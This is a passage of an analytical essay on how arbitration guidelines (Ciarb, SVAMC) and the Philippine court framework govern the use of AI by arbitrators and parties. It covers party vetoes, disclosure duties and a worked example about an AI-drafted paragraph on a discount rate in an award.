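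The weakness of sealing is that a party needs a reason to ask a court to unseal the material, and the best reasons may be in the material itself. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's partial answer is to ask the tribunal directly about its use of AI during the case. If an arbitrator denies using AI but the award suggests otherwise, the discrepancy is evidence. Courts would also have to require a specific ground, such as a fact in the award that is not in the case record, or losing parties would routinely ask for the prompts.

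### One party's veto

The veto that Article 9.1 of the Ciarb guideline seems to give each party can conflict with the arbitrator's duty to get the decision right. Suppose a contractor claims payment on 9,000 invoices and the tribunal suspects that some are duplicates. An AI tool could find them in an afternoon, but the contractor objects, perhaps to protect its suppliers' confidential prices or to hide duplicates it knows about.

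There is a strong case for the veto. The arbitrators have their power only because the parties gave it to them, and the documents belong to the parties. A party may also know something the tribunal doesn't, such as that the party's competitor owns the tool's maker. If it has to explain this to a tribunal eager to use the tool, it may worry about annoying the people who will decide its case.

The case against the veto is that parties don't normally control how arbitrators work. They can't forbid a tribunal to use a spreadsheet or to reread a contract. An absolute veto is also most useful to the party that expects to lose from greater accuracy. The other side is worse off if the tribunal misses the duplicates, and it shares the cost if the tribunal has to look for them by hand. At 60 hours and $500 an hour, a manual search would cost $30,000.

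Nobody has measured whether a ban on AI in arbitration lowers the quality of decisions or merely leads people to hide their AI use. The Los Angeles experiment with law students suggests that a ban could reduce accuracy somewhat in tasks that suit the tools. Finding duplicate invoices is one such task, because a person can confirm each match in seconds. For tasks such as assessing a witness, a ban might improve the decision.

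Some AI use is probably hidden, since one of the flawed US federal decisions of 2025 came from an intern who used ChatGPT against his chambers' policy. The temptation to hide it will grow if arbitrators rely increasingly on AI, as 52% of respondents in the White & Case survey predicted. Hidden use is also hard to detect when the output contains no hallucinations, as Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* suggests. The ICC task force's survey of current practice, which CMS describes, may provide some figures, but arbitrators who have ignored an objection are unlikely to report it.

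A ban on arbitrators' use of AI probably leads conscientious arbitrators to give up a useful check, while others keep using AI but can no longer ask a colleague to review the output, because that would reveal the breach. A ban on one named tool for one task should cause fewer of these problems than a ban on AI in general, which an arbitrator can breach by accident when she opens a research database that uses AI.

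The notice procedure in Ciarb's long template order may offer a way to avoid the veto. The order also lets the tribunal list uses that do not count as high-risk "notwithstanding" anything in the guideline. Listing a use exempts it from the order's notice procedure but not clearly from Article 9.1, so a party could still object to a listed tool. Article 9.1 allows the parties to agree that it will not apply, so a tribunal that wants to avoid this argument should ask them at the start to exclude it for the listed uses.

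A party could also use the notice procedure to delay the case, Mondaq warns, by turning the rounds of comments into side disputes. A simpler rule would require an objecting party to give a reason specific to the tool or the task, and let the tribunal decide within a few days. If the reason was confidentiality, the tribunal could use a tool that keeps the data on a private system. If the party had no good reason but still insisted on a manual search, the tribunal could take the extra cost into account when it divided the costs of the case.

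### Duties that fall only on the parties

Many courts seek disclosure of litigants' use of AI but reveal little about the courts' own use. A May 2024 notice from Canada's Federal Court requires court users to disclose AI-generated content, and courts in Manitoba and Yukon have similar rules, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*. Courts in Alberta, Nova Scotia and Québec, among others, encourage caution without requiring a declaration.

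American courts also differ on disclosure. Freshfields contrasts the Illinois Supreme Court's policy, which does not require parties to disclose AI use in their pleadings, with the practice of a federal magistrate judge in northern California. That judge requires parties to identify AI-generated evidence and any part of a pleading produced with AI, and may refuse to admit material they fail to disclose. Disclosure is meant to let the decision-maker evaluate the tools and methods behind the parties' submissions.

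There are good reasons to ask more of the parties than of judges. Parties want to win, so they have a motive to present weak material as strong, and their mistakes cost other people money. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog reports that in December 2025 a court in Abu Dhabi ordered a law firm that had cited AI-generated authorities to pay AED 282,508 (about $77,000), partly for the time opposing counsel wasted looking for them. A judge has no side to favour and gives reasons for her decisions, which can usually be appealed.

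But the magistrate judge's reason applies at least as well to decision-makers. If tools and methods matter in a brief, which the other side can answer, they should matter more in an award, which nobody can answer and which courts review only narrowly. The problem is worse because arbitrators can penalise a party that conceals its use of AI, but a party can't penalise arbitrators who do the same.

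Mondaq makes almost the opposite complaint, that Ciarb, the AAA-ICDR and the Stockholm institute all regulate the tribunal's use of AI more tightly than counsel's. Both complaints are fair, because arbitrators face stricter limits on what AI may do, while parties face stricter sanctions for hiding its use. Ciarb also forbids arbitrators to regulate a party's "private use" of AI if that use does not interfere with the proceedings and local courts generally allow it, but does not define "private use". Counsel could presumably use AI to predict how each arbitrator will react to an argument without ever disclosing it.

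The Philippine framework does the most to reverse the usual pattern. Marzan (2026) explains in *PHL Supreme Court adopts AI rules* that it also covers lawyers and litigants, but that judges, court officials and employees must make the disclosures it requires for court-issued documents. This seems right, since the public has a stronger claim to know how a judge works than how a litigant prepares.

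For arbitration, a fairer rule would apply to everyone and depend on how they use the output. Anyone who puts AI-generated content into a document that others have to rely on would name the tool and the task. Neither counsel nor arbitrators would have to disclose private preparation, such as testing an argument. The tribunal could write this into its first procedural order, which would also spare parties the awkwardness of questioning their arbitrators later. At the panel that Saluja and Chatterjee covered, Oliver Armas of the law firm Hogan Lovells said his tribunals' orders already specify which uses of AI are allowed and what people must disclose.

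### One arbitrator and two damages experts

All the conflicts can arise from a single paragraph. A seller wins on liability, and both sides' experts agree that it lost €1.5 million a year for ten years. They disagree only about the discount rate, the yearly percentage used to convert future money to its value today. The seller's expert uses 8% and the buyer's uses 12%. If each year's loss falls at the end of the year, the total loss is worth about €10.07 million at 8% and €8.48 million at 12%, a difference of roughly €1.59 million.

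One member of the three-person tribunal uploads both reports to an AI tool and asks it to compare them. The tool lists the experts' assumptions and adds a paragraph explaining why 12% better reflects the risks of the seller's business. She finds the paragraph persuasive and pastes it into the draft award with a few changes. Her two colleagues think she wrote the paragraph and approve the draft.

The table assumes that the tribunal has adopted the SVAMC or Ciarb text. The Philippine framework governs courts, so the table applies it as though the tribunal were a panel of judges.

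| | SVAMC | Ciarb | Philippine framework, by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member, before using the tool | Decides case by case whether to disclose | Should consult her colleagues and is encouraged to consult the parties | May use only an authorised tool |
| The member, when adopting the paragraph | Must have analysed the evidence herself | Should verify it, and should not have delegated this analysis | Must form her reasoning independently and disclose the use |
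| The colleagues | Must each do their own analysis | The same, and should hear about the tool from her | Must each reach their own conclusions |
| The parties | May never find out | Can comment, and one objection should stop the tool | Receive a notice but have no veto |
| The output | No general duty to keep it | No duty on arbitrators to keep it | She must keep it for a possible inquiry |

Whether the arbitrator breached Guideline 6 of the SVAMC guidelines depends almost entirely on what she did before she pasted the paragraph. If she had read both reports and worked out why 12% was the better rate, the tool only supplied the wording. If the paragraph persuaded her and she did not test it against the reports, it replaced her independent analysis, and she breached the guideline. The parties would probably have no way to tell which happened.

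The result changes if the paragraph contains a fact from outside the record, such as that similar companies use rates of 11 to 13%. Guideline 7 would then require her to put it to the parties first, and she might have this duty even if no guidelines on AI applied. Aceris Law notes that the UNCITRAL Model Law entitles each party to a full opportunity to present its case. The seller would have had no chance to respond to that figure.

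Ciarb's guidance would have discouraged her earlier, because Article 8.2 advises arbitrators not to delegate the kind of analysis involved in choosing between two experts. Ciarb would expect her to consider that advice before going ahead, even if both parties agreed to the tool. If Ciarb's long order applied, she could not have started alone, because "the Tribunal" must notify the parties of a high-risk use. Her colleagues would therefore have known about the tool before it produced anything.

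The Philippine framework allows legal research and summaries with an authorised tool, so comparing the reports may be acceptable. Adopting the paragraph is much harder to defend under the test that the Daily Tribune describes, because the paragraph may have been the "determinative basis" for €1.59 million of the award. The seller would at least learn from the notice that she had used AI on the expert reports. Olegario, in *Supreme Court Sets Governance Framework for Responsible Use of Human-Centered Augmented Intelligence*, adds that others must be able to trace, review and verify AI-assisted output. The Philippine analogy is loose on permission, because an arbitral tribunal has no supreme court above it to authorise its tools, and the nearest substitute is probably the parties' agreement.

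The member would be at fault under all three texts if she adopted the paragraph without thinking it through. The texts differ mainly on who would have had a chance to prevent it. SVAMC relies on the member herself. Ciarb also involves her colleagues and the parties, at the risk that the buyer or the seller blocks even a harmless comparison. The Philippine approach relies on prior approval of the tool and a record that someone can inspect afterwards.

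She could have kept most of the benefit by asking the tool only to list the experts' assumptions side by side, with page references. She could then have checked the list, shared it with her colleagues, and told the parties which tool she had used. Once the tribunal had settled on a rate, she could have written the paragraph herself.

If her colleagues discover the source of the paragraph before they sign, they can delete it and decide the rate again from the reports. The problem is harder if they discover it after the award. If both colleagues had independently preferred 12%, two of the three arbitrators reached the result properly, which is normally enough for a majority. The seller could still argue that it had agreed to have three people decide. No court appears to have ruled on whether one member's reliance on AI invalidates an award that the other two reached on their own.
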